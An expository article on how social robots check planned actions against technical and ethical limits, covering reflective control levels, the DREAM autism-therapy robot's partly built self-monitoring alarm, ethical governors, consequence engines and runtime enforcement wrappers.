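# How social robots check their own planned actions against technical and ethical limits

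## What a reflective level is and where it sits in a social robot's software

A social robot's main work is interacting with people through speech, gesture and movement. Researchers have built them for teaching, health care and therapy. Definitions vary, but Asprino, Ciancarini and colleagues (2020), in *A Reference Software Architecture for Social Robots*, find broad agreement on three features: a body, the ability to follow the social rules of the robot's role, and some ability to make decisions without a person.

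A robot that chooses its own words and movements will sometimes choose one that its body cannot carry out, or one that it can carry out but should not. Some designers therefore add an oversight component, software that checks each selected action against a set of limits before the robot moves or speaks. Cognitive scientists place this kind of self-checking at the reflective level of the mind, and roboticists have borrowed the term.

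### One prompt at three levels

In a therapy session, a small humanoid robot teaches a child with autism to imitate. The robot raises an arm and says "Do like me!", and the child copies the movement. Then the child turns away, but the next step in the therapist's script is to repeat the prompt. *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* (Esteban, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) describes such sessions and the software developed for them in the European project DREAM. The controller has three levels, and each plays a different part in what happens next.

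The reactive level responds immediately, without planning. It keeps the robot blinking, turns its head towards a sudden sound and monitors its balance. If the robot starts to fall, this level interrupts every other behaviour and triggers a movement that limits the damage. Blinking and glancing about also make the robot seem alive, so people accept it more readily.

The deliberative level plans and chooses the robot's actions. Three cameras and two depth sensors around the table track the child's gaze, face and joints. Classifiers turn these data into a probability for each behaviour the therapists defined in advance, and a further stage estimates the child's engagement, motivation and performance. Normally the deliberative level proposes the next step of the script. When engagement is this low, it can leave the script and propose something else, such as waving and calling the child's name,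 to regain the child's attention before the game continues.

The reflective level monitors the robot's own behaviour. The deliberative level works out how to regain a child's attention, and the reflective level only checks whether the planned wave and call are allowed. A child who looks away may have lost interest for a moment or may be refusing to play, and Esteban and colleagues give persisting after a refusal as their example of conduct that a therapy robot must avoid. The deliberative level is poorly suited to catching this because it selects actions for their usefulness to the session, and a fourth attempt to re-engage the child can seem useful even when it is wrong for this child.

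Diagrams usually show the reflective level on top, but in the flow of control, an oversight component sits between selecting an action and executing it. All three levels run at the same time, so the robot keeps blinking during the check.

### Where the three levels come from

Esteban and colleagues credit the scheme to two lines of work outside therapy. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, models human-like minds with reactive, deliberative and "meta-management" layers. Meta-management is roughly what others call reflection, but Sloman uses Beaudoin's 1994 term because it suggests control as well as monitoring. *Affect and machine design* (Norman, Ortony and Russell, 2003) draws lessons for autonomous machines from the way people combine cognition, which interprets the world, with affect, which evaluates it.

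Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gives an engineering argument for layers. A single control mechanism that has to cope with every circumstance becomes complex and hard to change. It is often simpler to leave an existing mechanism alone and add another that monitors its performance and modifies its behaviour. Without the extra layer, each module would need its own code to decide whether it should continue and, if not, which module should take over. Sloman's robotic example is Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture of 1986, which controls a robot through concurrent layers at different levels of abstraction. The argument does not require exactly three layers. A monitor can have its own monitor, and in principle designers could keep adding layers indefinitely, though in practice they soon stop.

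Sloman also distinguishes an "alarm" module from meta-management. The alarm is always on and normally only monitors, but in an emergency it can rapidly slow, redirect or freeze the rest of the system. To be fast it relies on pattern recognition, which may be crude, so it produces false alarms and misses. Meta-management is a wider set of functions, one of which is to determine when an alarm may interrupt what the system is doing. The DREAM designers assigned the reflective level to a self-monitoring subsystem and modelled it on the alarm.

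In the psychological version of the scheme, Ortony, Norman and Revelle distinguish reactive, routine and reflective levels. The reflective level receives no perceptual input and sends no output to the motor system. It works only on what the other levels supply and can affect behaviour only through them. A robot's oversight component built strictly on that plan could influence the other levels but could not directly stop an arm. Designers have mostly given it more access to the robot's hardware. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) proposes an architecture whose reflective layer takes data straight from the sensors and can intervene directly at the actuators, the parts that move the robot.

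Most social robots have no reflective level. Asprino and colleagues analysed 24 papers on social robot systems and found that almost all of them separate a deliberative level from an "automatic" one, which handles sensors, motors and basic speech functions. The common structure they extracted does not include a reflective level. Some of the systems have a supervisory controller, an interface through which a person can govern the robot remotely. Researchers use it in "Wizard of Oz" experiments, where an unseen operator runs a robot that the participants believe to be autonomous. In those systems, the operator makes any judgement about whether an action is acceptable. R. James Firby's well-known "three-layer architecture" for robots has no reflective level either. Its layers are feedback control, plan execution and slow deliberation.

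### The limits and the cycle that applies them

A proposed action is a movement, utterance or plan step that the robot has selected but not yet carried out. The oversight component compares it with technical and ethical limits.

A technical limit comes from the robot's body, sensors, software or competence, or from physical safety. For example, the NAO robot in DREAM is small, so its arm cannot reach every point that a taller robot could touch. The speech recognition software that Esteban and colleagues used handled only English, so the robot could not process a reply in any other language.

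An ethical limit concerns what a robot may do to or with people. For example, a rule may forbid the robot to press on when a child refuses, or a therapist may ban a behaviour for a child who is sensitive to it. The British standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, covers a wider range of hazards, including deception, loss of privacy and addiction (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018, *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*).

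Physical safety could count as either a technical or an ethical limit. Hitting a child with a moving arm is plainly a moral matter, and Winfield and Jirotka treat the safety standard for personal care robots as the expression of an ethical principle. The reason for counting safety as technical is practical, since distance, speed and force can be measured and engineers can set thresholds for them, whereas no sensor measures refusal. The two kinds of limit also interact, because a robot that cannot understand a child's "no" will break the rule about refusals without detecting the refusal.

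The check is one step in a short cycle that begins when the deliberative level proposes an action. The oversight component tests the action against the stored limits, given the current state of the robot and the people around it, and then passes it unchanged, changes it or blocks it. For example, when the target of a reaching gesture is too far away, the DREAM gesture software changes the action and has the robot point at the object instead. A call to a child who has already refused might be blocked. The robot then carries out the original action or a substitute, and the software records what happened.

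The checker need not be software. Esteban and colleagues describe a method named SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) that runs the same cycle with a therapist in the middle:

1. A learning algorithm selects an action from the current state of the interaction and proposes it to the therapist.
2. The therapist has a short time window in which to choose a different action.
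3. The robot carries out the therapist's choice or, if the therapist did nothing, the original proposal.
4. The algorithm takes in the decision and adjusts its later proposals.

In a first study, the therapist's workload fell as the robot learned. Silence counts as approval, which keeps the session moving but also means that a distracted therapist approves everything.

The recording step of the cycle serves two purposes. In SPARC, the robot learns from the record of corrections. Winfield and Jirotka want records for investigators. They propose an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that continuously stores sensor data and internal status. They note that it would help people find out why a robot did what it did, but would not guarantee an explanation. An oversight component should also log the proposals it blocks. Otherwise, investigators could not tell a robot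 that repeatedly tried to do something harmful from one that never tried.

### Weak and strong reflection

People use "reflective" for two very different abilities. A robot is reflective in the weak sense if it compares its planned output with limits, which is all the cycle above requires. It is reflective in the strong sense if it reasons about its own reasoning, its values, and what people believe and want.

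Lewis and Sarkadi, AI researchers at Ontario Tech University and King's College London, sort reflective agents into four tiers that show how wide the range is between weak and strong reflection, though they don't use those labels. Even an agent in the lowest tier does more than consult a list. It has models of itself and of others, tests its proposed actions with what-if questions, and can block some of them. In the therapy room, it would predict that another call is likely to upset the child. A tier-two agent also learns new models from experience, so it might associate one child's turning away with loud music. A tier-three agent can also propose several ways of proceeding, including safe ways of disengaging. A tier-four agent can also recast its own models in new terms. For example, it might replace a single score for "engagement" with separate ideas of tiredness and refusal.

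Sloman similarly distinguishes trivial from non-trivial introspection. A program that checks the contents of a register is introspecting in a trivial way. Non-trivial introspection needs subsystems that observe the rest of the system while it runs and describe its states at a high level, as goals or representations. It also needs a way to represent beliefs that the system does not share. In Sloman's example, an observer has to represent a man's belief that there are fairies in his garden, and his goal of keeping them happy, without believing in fairies.

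Some ethical limits require stronger reflection than others. To test whether a sentence would deceive a child, a robot needs some representation of what the child will believe after hearing it, but it can enforce a ban on ten particular sentences without one. If the robot is capable only of weak reflection, its designers must do the stronger reasoning in advance and give the robot a list of banned sentences.

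The robots in this literature are reflective in the weak sense at most. For DREAM, Esteban and colleagues regard a complete "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel, as unrealistic in the near future, and they explicitly replaced it with a few indicators of engagement, motivation and performance. Some experimental robots built by Winfield and co-workers, which simulate the results of their actions for themselves and others, partly reach Lewis and Sarkadi's lowest tier.

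Lewis and Sarkadi go further and describe reflection as "utterly missing" from mainstream AI, though they note that many of the necessary components already exist and have yet to be integrated. They base this on a reading of standard architectures, in which they found no reflective loop. This is good evidence about design but weaker evidence about behaviour, since a system might do some reflective work without a separate module for it, and Lewis and Sarkadi accept that such processes could emerge from complexity. Since 2023, language models that can write out an assessment of their own plan have made the claim harder to defend. For a social robot, the practical question is whether the result of such an assessment reaches the motors in time to change what the robot does.

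### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

How much a robot reasons about itself is separate from whether that reasoning concerns ethics. On the ethical question, most writers start from the classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* by the philosopher James Moor. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, such as the cockpit device that warns a pilot of approaching ground and the cash machine that must pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information across a variety of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor describes them as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Full ethical agents, such as normal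 adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

For oversight components, the important distinction is between implicit and explicit ethical agents, and it is less sharp than it looks. Suppose a robot stops prompting after a second refusal because a programmer wrote that rule. On Moor's account this is close to a cash machine, since the robot responds automatically to a fixed situation and a person did the ethical thinking beforehand. Winfield and Jirotka use a looser definition. They count a machine as explicit if it directly encodes or learns ethics and determines its actions on that basis, so a robot with a stored set of ethical rules could qualify. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor allows that in some cases the difference may be only one of degree. When someone describes a robot as an explicit ethical agent, it is therefore useful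 to find out whether it can handle a conflict between two of its rules that nobody foresaw.

Moor's distinction is also independent of the one between weak and strong reflection. A balance check is weakly reflective and implicitly ethical. An ethical governor, which sits between action selection and the motors and can forbid or change an action on ethical grounds, may count as explicitly ethical even though it does not reason about its own reasoning. A program could also examine its own planning in depth without considering ethics.

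Opinions differ on which kind of ethical agent to build. Moor thinks that stopping at implicit agents is "to be content with too little", because robots are becoming more autonomous, though he regards the lack of common-sense knowledge as probably the most serious objection to explicit ones. Winfield and Jirotka want every robot to be at least an implicit ethical agent. In 2018 they described explicit agents as still a subject of basic research, and they expect them to need more human supervision because of the consequences of a wrong ethical choice. Even if a robot could make a decision competently, that would not settle whether it should. In Moor's example, a robot is well able to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, but she would still, with good reason, prefer to choose for herself.

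## The self-monitoring alarm planned for the DREAM therapy robot, and what was built

The designers of the DREAM robot gave a therapist the final say over every action. They also specified an alarm so that the robot could recognise for itself when it should stop and ask for help, but the part that depended on the robot's own judgement was never used in therapy. The project's published plans, progress reports and code document the alarm's development from specification to delivery.

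### The therapy sessions

DREAM (Development of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders) was a European-funded project that ran from April 2014 to March 2019. According to its entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the robot would work alone for limited periods under a therapist's supervision and would "operate under strict ethical rules".

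Psychologists from Babeş-Bolyai University in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, ran the therapy. The child sat at a small table, about 30 centimetres from the NAO robot, and an adult mediated between the two. The sessions trained imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as one's partner), skills that Esteban and colleagues regard as the basis of wider social abilities. For turn-taking, the child dragged pictures across a 26-inch touchscreen and the robot appeared to do the same. Each task consisted of short, repeated trials in which the robot gave a prompt, the child responded and the robot gave feedback.

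Therapists wrote each session in advance as a script, using a graphical tool that the engineers made for them. Each step contained an action for the robot and, where necessary, the response the child should give and the time allowed for it. So before a session began, a clinician had approved nearly everything the robot might do. But the therapists could not know in advance whether a step would still be suitable when the robot reached it, because by then the child might have become frightened, moved too close or refused to play.

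Billing (2019), in *D3.4.5 System Integration Progress Report*, reports 76 children and 364 hours of recorded therapy in the main evaluation of 2017 and 2018. Of the children, 37 worked with the robot and 39 had standard therapy with a person.

### How a suggested action reached the robot

The software had three main parts. One interpreted the sensor data, another classified the child's behaviour, and the third, the "social cognitive controller", selected the robot's actions. In DREAM's *D6.3.2 Deliberative Subsystem* (2016), the controller has five subsystems. The reactive, deliberative and self-monitoring subsystems work at the three levels of control. The attention subsystem determines where the robot directs its attention, and the expression and actuation subsystem turns the selected action into movement and sound.

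The engineers later merged the reactive and attention subsystems. They wrote each part of the controller as a separate program and connected the programs through YARP, software that lets parts of a robot exchange messages through named ports.

DREAM's *D6.3 Deliberative Subsystem* (2019) describes how a step in a therapy script becomes a robot action. If the next step in an imitation script is the "fly" gesture, with both arms stretched out to the sides, a program called the script manager passes it to the deliberative subsystem, which suggests it as the robot's next action. The suggestion goes through the self-monitoring subsystem to the therapist's screen. After a delay the robot carries it out automatically, unless the therapist starts it sooner or selects a different action. The software sends any correction back to both subsystems. In this arrangement, which DREAM calls supervised autonomy,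 the robot chooses its actions and a person can overrule each one before the robot carries it out.

This is a good position for an oversight component, because every suggestion passes through it before the robot moves. It is less suited to checking technical limits, because the designers wanted the controller to work with different robots. The subsystems therefore exchange general descriptions of actions, and only the actuation software converts these into joint angles for NAO. An alarm in the self-monitoring subsystem would have needed a message from the actuation software to detect that NAO's arm was too short for a gesture.

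### The alarm that the designers specified

Esteban and colleagues describe the alarm in a few paragraphs. Its definition hardly changed during the project and appears in almost the same words in the DREAM reports of 2016 and March 2019.

Like Sloman's alarm module, the self-monitoring subsystem is always on and normally only monitors. Its internal alarm goes off if the robot detects that it "cannot act" for technical or ethical reasons, and its external alarm goes off if the therapist overrules the robot's choice of behaviour.

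When either alarm goes off, the robot must start an appropriate behaviour, because a robot that freezes may look unnatural to the child. After an internal alarm, it switches to "neutral interaction" and asks the therapist for help. Esteban and colleagues do not define neutral interaction. Blinking and glancing around would fit, since the reactive level can supply them without any new decision. They also leave open whether the child should be able to tell that the therapist has overruled the robot.

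They use two names for the level at which the subsystem works. When they introduce the controller, they list reactive, deliberative and "reflective" levels, but in the passage on self-monitoring they write "reflexive". They mean "reflective", because self-monitoring is their counterpart to the third level on that list, and a reflex in the ordinary sense belongs to the reactive level.

The external alarm needs only a screen with buttons, since the therapist does all the judging. The internal alarm requires the robot to detect its own problems, and its definition covers both technical and ethical ones. A technical problem often produces a signal of its own. For example, if a toy is out of reach, the software finds no arm position that would touch it. An ethical problem produces no such signal, because a robot that is about to repeat a prompt to a child who has refused can carry out every motor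 command successfully. Some other part of the software has to determine that the robot "cannot act", and the specification contains no method for doing so.

Emmanuel Senft and three colleagues at Plymouth University came closest to supplying one. Their short outline, *When is it better to give up?* (2015), appears as an annex to the 2016 DREAM report. It concerns the selection of actions in general, but it contains concrete reasons for a robot to hand control to the therapist:

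- A scripted movement could hurt a child who is too close, and automatic attempts to avoid a collision have failed.
- The next action is one to which children react strongly, or one that therapists have marked as needing approval every time.
- The interaction has broken down, for example because the child no longer engages with the robot, and the robot lacks the competence to continue.

Senft and colleagues considered two ways to trigger the handover. With a rule-based mechanism, the robot consults the therapist as soon as it reaches a specified state, such as a level of engagement outside a set range. With a predictive mechanism, the robot uses its experience with this child and others to compare the likely results of stopping and continuing. The rule is much easier to build, but someone has to choose the range, and a range that suits one child may be wrong for another. At that stage they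 had only a plan for testing the idea with children.

The simplest of these proposals is to mark certain actions as always needing approval. This requires no perception, because the software only has to look up the action in a list. Esteban and colleagues had a similar list in mind when they wrote that therapists could rule out types of behaviour for a particular child.

### What the engineers delivered

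DREAM's *D3.4.3 System Integration Progress Report* (2017) lists a self-monitoring component among fifteen that engineers added to the system in the project's third year. By the end of the project, this component worked as a logging mechanism connected to the therapist's screen. A rule-based alarm for technical limitations and ethical issues was still a plan for future applications.

| Specified in 2017 | In place at the end of the project |
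|---|---|
| Always on, normally only monitoring | Yes: suggestions passed through the component on their way to the therapist |
| External alarm when the therapist overrules the robot | Yes: the therapist could replace a suggested action on the screen |
| Internal alarm for a technical limitation | No alarm, though a reaction to falls ran in another component |
| Internal alarm for an ethical issue | No alarm, only a white paper on what one would require |
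| Neutral interaction and a call for help after an internal alarm | No internal alarm to set them off, so the therapist had to notice the problem |

The engineers also reduced the robot's freedom to depart from the script. In the 2017 design, the deliberative subsystem could respond to a child's loss of interest by proposing something else. In the working system, according to the 2019 DREAM report, the therapist suggested such corrections, and the team was still researching how the robot could learn to suggest them. SPARC, the method for learning from a therapist's corrections, remained outside the core software. The internal alarm was therefore less urgent, because the robot rarely proposed actions of its own that needed checking, but it was still needed because a scripted prompt can also come at the wrong moment.

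The developers had earlier dropped some of the signals that an internal alarm could have used. In June 2016 they met in Skövde, Sweden, to make sure the system would be ready for tests the following February. The original design gave the controller two numbers for the child's engagement, an estimate and the software's confidence in it. According to the minutes, which the 2017 DREAM report reproduces, the developers agreed to replace both with a single yes-or-no flag that depended on whether the child was smiling, making eye contact with the robot and positioned in front of it. They also dropped the confidence value for the child's performance.

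The flag was enough for running a script but a poor basis for an alarm, because an upset child and a briefly distracted one could both count as "not engaged". Esteban and colleagues wanted the robot to call on the therapist when it could not reliably interpret a situation. A low confidence value would have been an obvious trigger, but these values were lost. Without them, the controller could no longer tell a doubtful reading from a clear one, although the software that classified the child's behaviour could still report complete failure.

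The team had difficulty getting the components to run together, even without an alarm. The complete system failed to run at an integration meeting in January 2017. It ran in Romania the next month, when the team held four trials with typically developing children. James Kennedy, the Plymouth researcher who put the parts together that week, noted that the system occasionally got stuck in the loop that handles suggested actions. The programs in this loop had to both act on messages and forward them, and an unfinished read could block the reply. Kennedy suspected that the problem came from the way the software wrote its logs. By April the team had fixed most of the remaining faults.

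Kennedy did not identify the program that stalled, but the self-monitoring component belonged to the same group, and every suggestion passed through it. A component in that position can stop the robot if it stalls, and DREAM's designers particularly wanted to avoid a robot that freezes in front of a child. An oversight component therefore needs its own protection against stalling, such as a time limit after which the robot does something harmless.

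### What the logs recorded

DREAM kept two kinds of record. The first was a file for each child, containing the child's details and the script and scores from every session. The therapists could export the results to a spreadsheet. Billing explains that this file did not include the exact time of each assessment or the reason for it. This became a serious problem when unexpected events in therapy forced the team to revise the scoring guidelines, because nobody could trace a score back to what the child had done.

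The second record was a set of text files containing the messages passed between components. Each row contained the receiving port, the time to the millisecond and the message text. The team combined these files with the video recordings in ELAN, a video annotation program, so that a therapist could go from a score to the moment that produced it. The team had almost 30,000 scores from more than 4,000 sessions, and nearly 100 terabytes of video.

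A record of messages is a reasonable start for an oversight component's log, since the therapist's corrections also travelled between components as messages. However, Billing describes using the logs to explain children's scores, not to study corrections. Billing also attributes all of these files to a separate logging program, so it is hard to tell how much the self-monitoring component itself recorded. Even a complete log of corrections would have shown only which action the therapist preferred, not whether the therapist was worried about distress, worried about safety or simply saw a better way to teach the skill. To help designers write ethical rules, a log needs a short reason next to each override.

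Outside researchers cannot use the public dataset to work out how often therapists overruled the robot, or how often an internal alarm would have gone off before the therapist intervened, because it does not contain the robot's actions or the therapists' corrections. DREAM designed the dataset to protect the children's identities, so it contains body positions, head direction and gaze, along with basic details such as age, task and type of therapy.

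### Why the ethical alarm became a white paper

DREAM had promised the Commission a separate report on the self-monitoring subsystem. *D6.5 Self-monitoring sub-system* followed on 1 May 2019, a month after the project ended. It describes a component that would monitor the robot's decisions at a "meta-level" and prevent actions that could cause distress or harm. Its seven contributors judged that the state of the art was not mature enough to build this component, so they wrote a white paper about the capabilities it would require.

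They worked through three situations in which a social robot would face an ethical decision and derived requirements for perception, reasoning and action. The robot would have to perceive people's emotions and intentions, understand the context and have a theory of mind. It would also have to foresee the effects of its actions and respond appropriately, including by contacting someone else. In 2019 they thought robots were a long way from meeting these requirements and considered it an open question whether a machine could ever have ethics of its own.

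This is a convincing case against a robot that makes its own ethical judgements in unfamiliar situations. It explains less well why DREAM did not deliver an alarm, because the 2017 specification only required the robot to detect a problem, do something neutral and call a person who was already in the room. According to the white paper, delegating ethical decisions to a human in this way would scale more easily than having a therapist supervise every action, but the robot would still need considerable sensing and reasoning to recognise that a decision was an ethical one.

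This objection is strong for a child's refusal, because the therapy took place in Romania and the English-only speech recognition could not have picked up a spoken "no". The plans for the working system included detecting that a child was speaking, but that is not enough to identify a refusal. The objection has little force against a list of behaviours that a therapist has banned for one child, or a cap on how many times the robot may repeat a prompt. The contributors accept that such fixed rules, which they call "superficial" ethical behaviour, would be much simpler to achieve, although designers would still have to decide what the robot should do in each case.

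DREAM also had practical reasons to do without an alarm. The therapist was already watching, and false alarms would have added to the workload that the project wanted to reduce. According to the white paper, the designers "settled on" keeping a therapist in the loop because the technology for ensuring ethical behaviour was missing. Supervision covered cases that a simple rule could have caught as well as cases that no robot of the time could have recognised.

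The project had explicit ethical rules, but it wrote them for people to follow. DREAM's *D7.1 Robot Ethics Manual* (2015) provides for a period of play before the tasks begin, modelled on one of about ten minutes in earlier experiments, so that the child can get used to the robot. It also recommends letting a child who shows increased distress leave the experiment. A program could enforce the play period with a timer, but the rule about distress depends on someone recognising it, which in DREAM was the psychologist's job.

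The decision to stop at a white paper reflects one team's judgment in 2019 that, with a therapist always present, an alarm was not worth the effort. DREAM never tried a simple alarm on children, so the decision is not evidence that one would have failed. The project also never tested whether therapists catch every problem in time, although it treated the alarm as unnecessary on that assumption.

DREAM has released the system's code under an open-source licence, and some of its members have continued the work. *DREAM Lite* (Mazel, 2021) describes how to use the project's therapy protocols in real-life settings, where clinicians ran a new study with them. Anyone who wants to test the rule-based alarm could start from the published code, which already routes the robot's suggestions through a self-monitoring component.

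## Where the check sits in the control loop and how fast it must be

In DREAM, every suggested action passed through the self-monitoring component before reaching the therapist's screen. Other designers have put the check inside the planner, alongside the controller or around the whole robot. The position affects which problems the check can catch, whether it can only block an action or also require one, and how long it can take.

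| Position | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the planner | A goal, the state of the world, and limits written as costs or constraints | A plan that already takes the limits into account |
| Between action selection and the motors | One proposed action and evidence about the situation | The same action, a changed one or none |
| In parallel with the controller | Several candidate actions and the current state | A score for each candidate, or a shorter list |
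| Around the whole robot | Sensor data and the robot's status | Tasks that replace what the robot had planned |

### Inside the planner

A planner searches for a sequence of steps that reaches a goal, and designers can build limits into the search as penalties or constraints. A penalty makes a plan less attractive without ruling it out. Suppose a therapy robot's planner awards 10 points for completing a task and deducts 4 for each prompt after a refusal. If two more prompts would complete the task, the robot will keep prompting, because 10 minus 8 is still positive. A constraint rules out a plan whatever its reward, but if every plan breaks some constraint, the planner returns no plan.

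ETHAN, a system tested on emergencies involving unmanned aircraft, uses a ranking instead. Its planner labels each candidate plan with the principles it would violate, such as a rule of the air or the ban on hitting people, and a separate program selects the plan with the least serious violation (Dennis and Fisher, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, 2018). ETHAN's developers used model checking, which explores every possible run of a program, to test that it chose a plan that violated a principle only when all the alternatives were worse. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes the ranking as a total order, so it covers every pair of principles. For a social robot, someone would have to decide in advance whether frightening a child is worse than revealing a secret.

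A planner considers a whole sequence of actions and can look for another way to reach the goal. But it judges the plan using the same picture of the world it used to make the plan, so a wrong estimate of where a child is sitting makes both the plan and the check wrong. Engineers also find it harder to test the limits separately when the planner handles them together with the goal. And a plan that was acceptable at the start of a session can become unacceptable five minutes later, so the robot has to plan again or rely on a later check.

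### Between action selection and the motors

The best-known component in this position is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for autonomous weapons. They published a prototype in 2009 and borrowed the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

In Dennis and Fisher's account, the governor intercepts any command that involves lethal force. One part turns information about the situation into logical statements, and another compares these with prohibitions and obligations taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack breaks a prohibition or no obligation supports it, the governor blocks it. Otherwise it searches for the weapon and release position that would do the least collateral damage. In one simulation, the governor blocked a drone's planned attack on soldiers gathered in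 a cemetery because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. The tests supplied the facts about each target in advance, so they showed that the rules worked on correct information but not whether a real drone could obtain it. The science writer Paul Hyman reported that it was "anyone's guess" whether the US Department of Defense would use the design.

Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that the architecture was meant to be general. The group rebuilt it for health care, where it monitors conversations between a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease. People with Parkinson's often lose control of their facial muscles, and caregivers who miss the usual facial cues may treat them worse. The new governor detects signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and responds with words or gestures.

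A governor can check every action in the same way, whether the action came from a script, a learned policy or a programming error. Because it is small and separate, engineers can verify it without analysing the rest of the robot. But it can only check actions the robot proposes. If a child climbs onto the table and the robot has selected no action, the governor has nothing to block. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that a veto is therefore insufficient, since a robot can also allow harm by doing nothing. The obligations in Arkin's military governor did not solve this problem, because a missing obligation could block an attack but could not make the robot start another action.

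Whether a governor can interrupt an action depends on how the robot divides its commands. If a three-second gesture is a single command, the governor checks it once and the arm then completes the movement. If the controller sends a new motor command many times a second, the governor can check each one and stop the arm halfway.

### In parallel with the controller

A check can also run continuously beside the controller. Alan Winfield's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) describes a consequence engine that works this way. It uses a simulator inside the robot to predict the outcome of each candidate action, blocks actions with bad outcomes, and lets the controller choose among the rest.

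Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine as a filter. It keeps the actions that are best for the people present, then narrows these to the ones best for the robot. The controller then picks the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its goal, so the goal only decides between actions that are ethically equal.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, gave the parallel layer more power. In their experiments, one NAO robot played a human and another ran the ethical layer. The second robot set off for one location while the "human" walked towards another that the experimenters had designated dangerous. The layer replaced the robot's destination with a point on the human's path. After the "human" had stopped, the robot went on to its original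 goal. The layer could interrupt the walk because it kept evaluating the options while the robot moved.

When the robot repeatedly evaluates two options with nearly equal scores, noise in the measurements can make it switch back and forth between them. Vanderelst and Winfield therefore let the layer enforce an option only if its score exceeded the next best by at least 0.2. A wider margin makes the robot's behaviour steadier but can delay a needed change.

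A parallel layer can choose only among the candidates it receives. In the first version of the consequence engine, the controller divided the small test arena into a grid and offered every square as a destination, which would be impractical in an ordinary room. In the NAO version, the controller offered positions on the human's predicted path, so its programmer had already anticipated rescues. Bremner and colleagues moved the generation of rescue options into the ethical layer. If every task from the controller leaves the human too close to danger, a planner in the layer generates three points at which the robot could intercept the human. The layer can then make the robot take an action that the controller did not propose. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the method for this one situation and that it does not generalise well.

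### Around the whole robot

Software engineers use a loop called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over a shared base of knowledge) for systems that adapt while they run. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrapped such a loop, SLEEC@run.time, around a robot that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre.

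Suppose a patient stops exercising, and the robot's encouragement fails because the exercises are causing pain. The monitoring step turns the sensor data into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". The analysis step compares these conditions with the stored rules, and the planning step determines that the robot must suspend the session and alert a nurse. The execution step turns this decision into tasks for the robot's own behaviour manager, which puts them ahead of anything the robot had planned.

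Because a condition in the world starts the loop, a wrapper can require an action when the robot has proposed none. Engineers can also change the rules without rewriting the robot's main software. Unlike the governor, however, De Sanctis and colleagues' rules don't check the actions the robot selects. They are triggered by conditions concerning the patient, the room or someone's request, so they would not catch a cruel sentence the robot composed. De Sanctis and colleagues also leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary mission software.

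The wrapper depends on the robot to carry out its commands, but the robot may not be able to do so immediately. It must first reach a quiescent state, a stable condition in which it can safely change what it is doing. For example, a walking robot may need to put its raised foot down before turning back.

### Shared errors and conflicting commands

A separate checker can still make the same mistakes as the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues' monitor gets its information through the robot's own perception system. In the NAO experiments, the ethical layer based its predictions on positions from overhead cameras that tracked both robots. If the tracked position of the "human" had been off by a metre, the layer could have chosen the wrong action even with correct rules.

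Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, warn that attacks on perception can lead to unsafe actions without triggering a high-level check on meaning. They describe the layer of sensors and motors as the last line of defence against physical harm. A bumper or distance sensor that can stop the motors directly helps because it does not depend on the cameras. It does not protect against a misheard refusal. To guard against that, the checker would need confidence values like those that DREAM's developers dropped.

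Several checkers can also have conflicting requirements. A distance check might require the robot to back away from a distressed child while a rule about distress requires it to stay close. If both send commands to the motors, the robot may move back and forth. Dennis and Fisher propose that separate reasoners assess the options for safety, privacy and other ethical features, and that a single arbiter weigh their findings and return one decision. As of 2018, they had not implemented this.

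An emergency stop should not need an arbiter's approval, because the delay could make the robot stop too late. A simple arrangement lets any layer block an action, but requires an action demanded by one layer to pass the checks in the layers below. A rule could then order the robot to fetch a nurse, and the distance check could still stop it from knocking over a child on the way.

### From a trajectory to a plan

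Vanderelst and Winfield note that a checker can examine goals, tasks or individual movements. In a social robot, these include plan steps, sentences, gestures and trajectories. A check at one level can miss problems that are obvious at another.

A trajectory is the path of the robot's body over time. Software can compare the robot's speed and distance from people with fixed limits, but the trajectory contains no information about what the movement means. A raised arm can stay clear of everyone and still frighten a child, so the check on a gesture has to consider the whole movement and who is watching. The check on a sentence has to test its content, for example whether it deceives the listener or reveals something private. The check on a plan step also has to consider context, because an otherwise harmless sentence such as "Do like me!" may be wrong after a refusal.

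Bremner and colleagues placed their checking layer between tasks and motor actions because that level best matched their rules, which concerned danger to people and robots. The right level depends on the rule. For example, a rule about deception cannot be tested on a list of joint angles. A robot with several kinds of limit will therefore usually need checks at several levels.

### Harmless steps in a harmful plan

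Even a check on every step can approve a harmful plan. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) includes a formal rule for judging a plan π from its actions, based on work by Lindner and colleagues:

φ = ⋀ ¬Bad(a), for every action a in π

This rule permits a plan if none of its actions is bad in itself. If lying counts as bad, the rule rejects every plan that includes a lie. But some harm comes from combining actions that are each acceptable alone.

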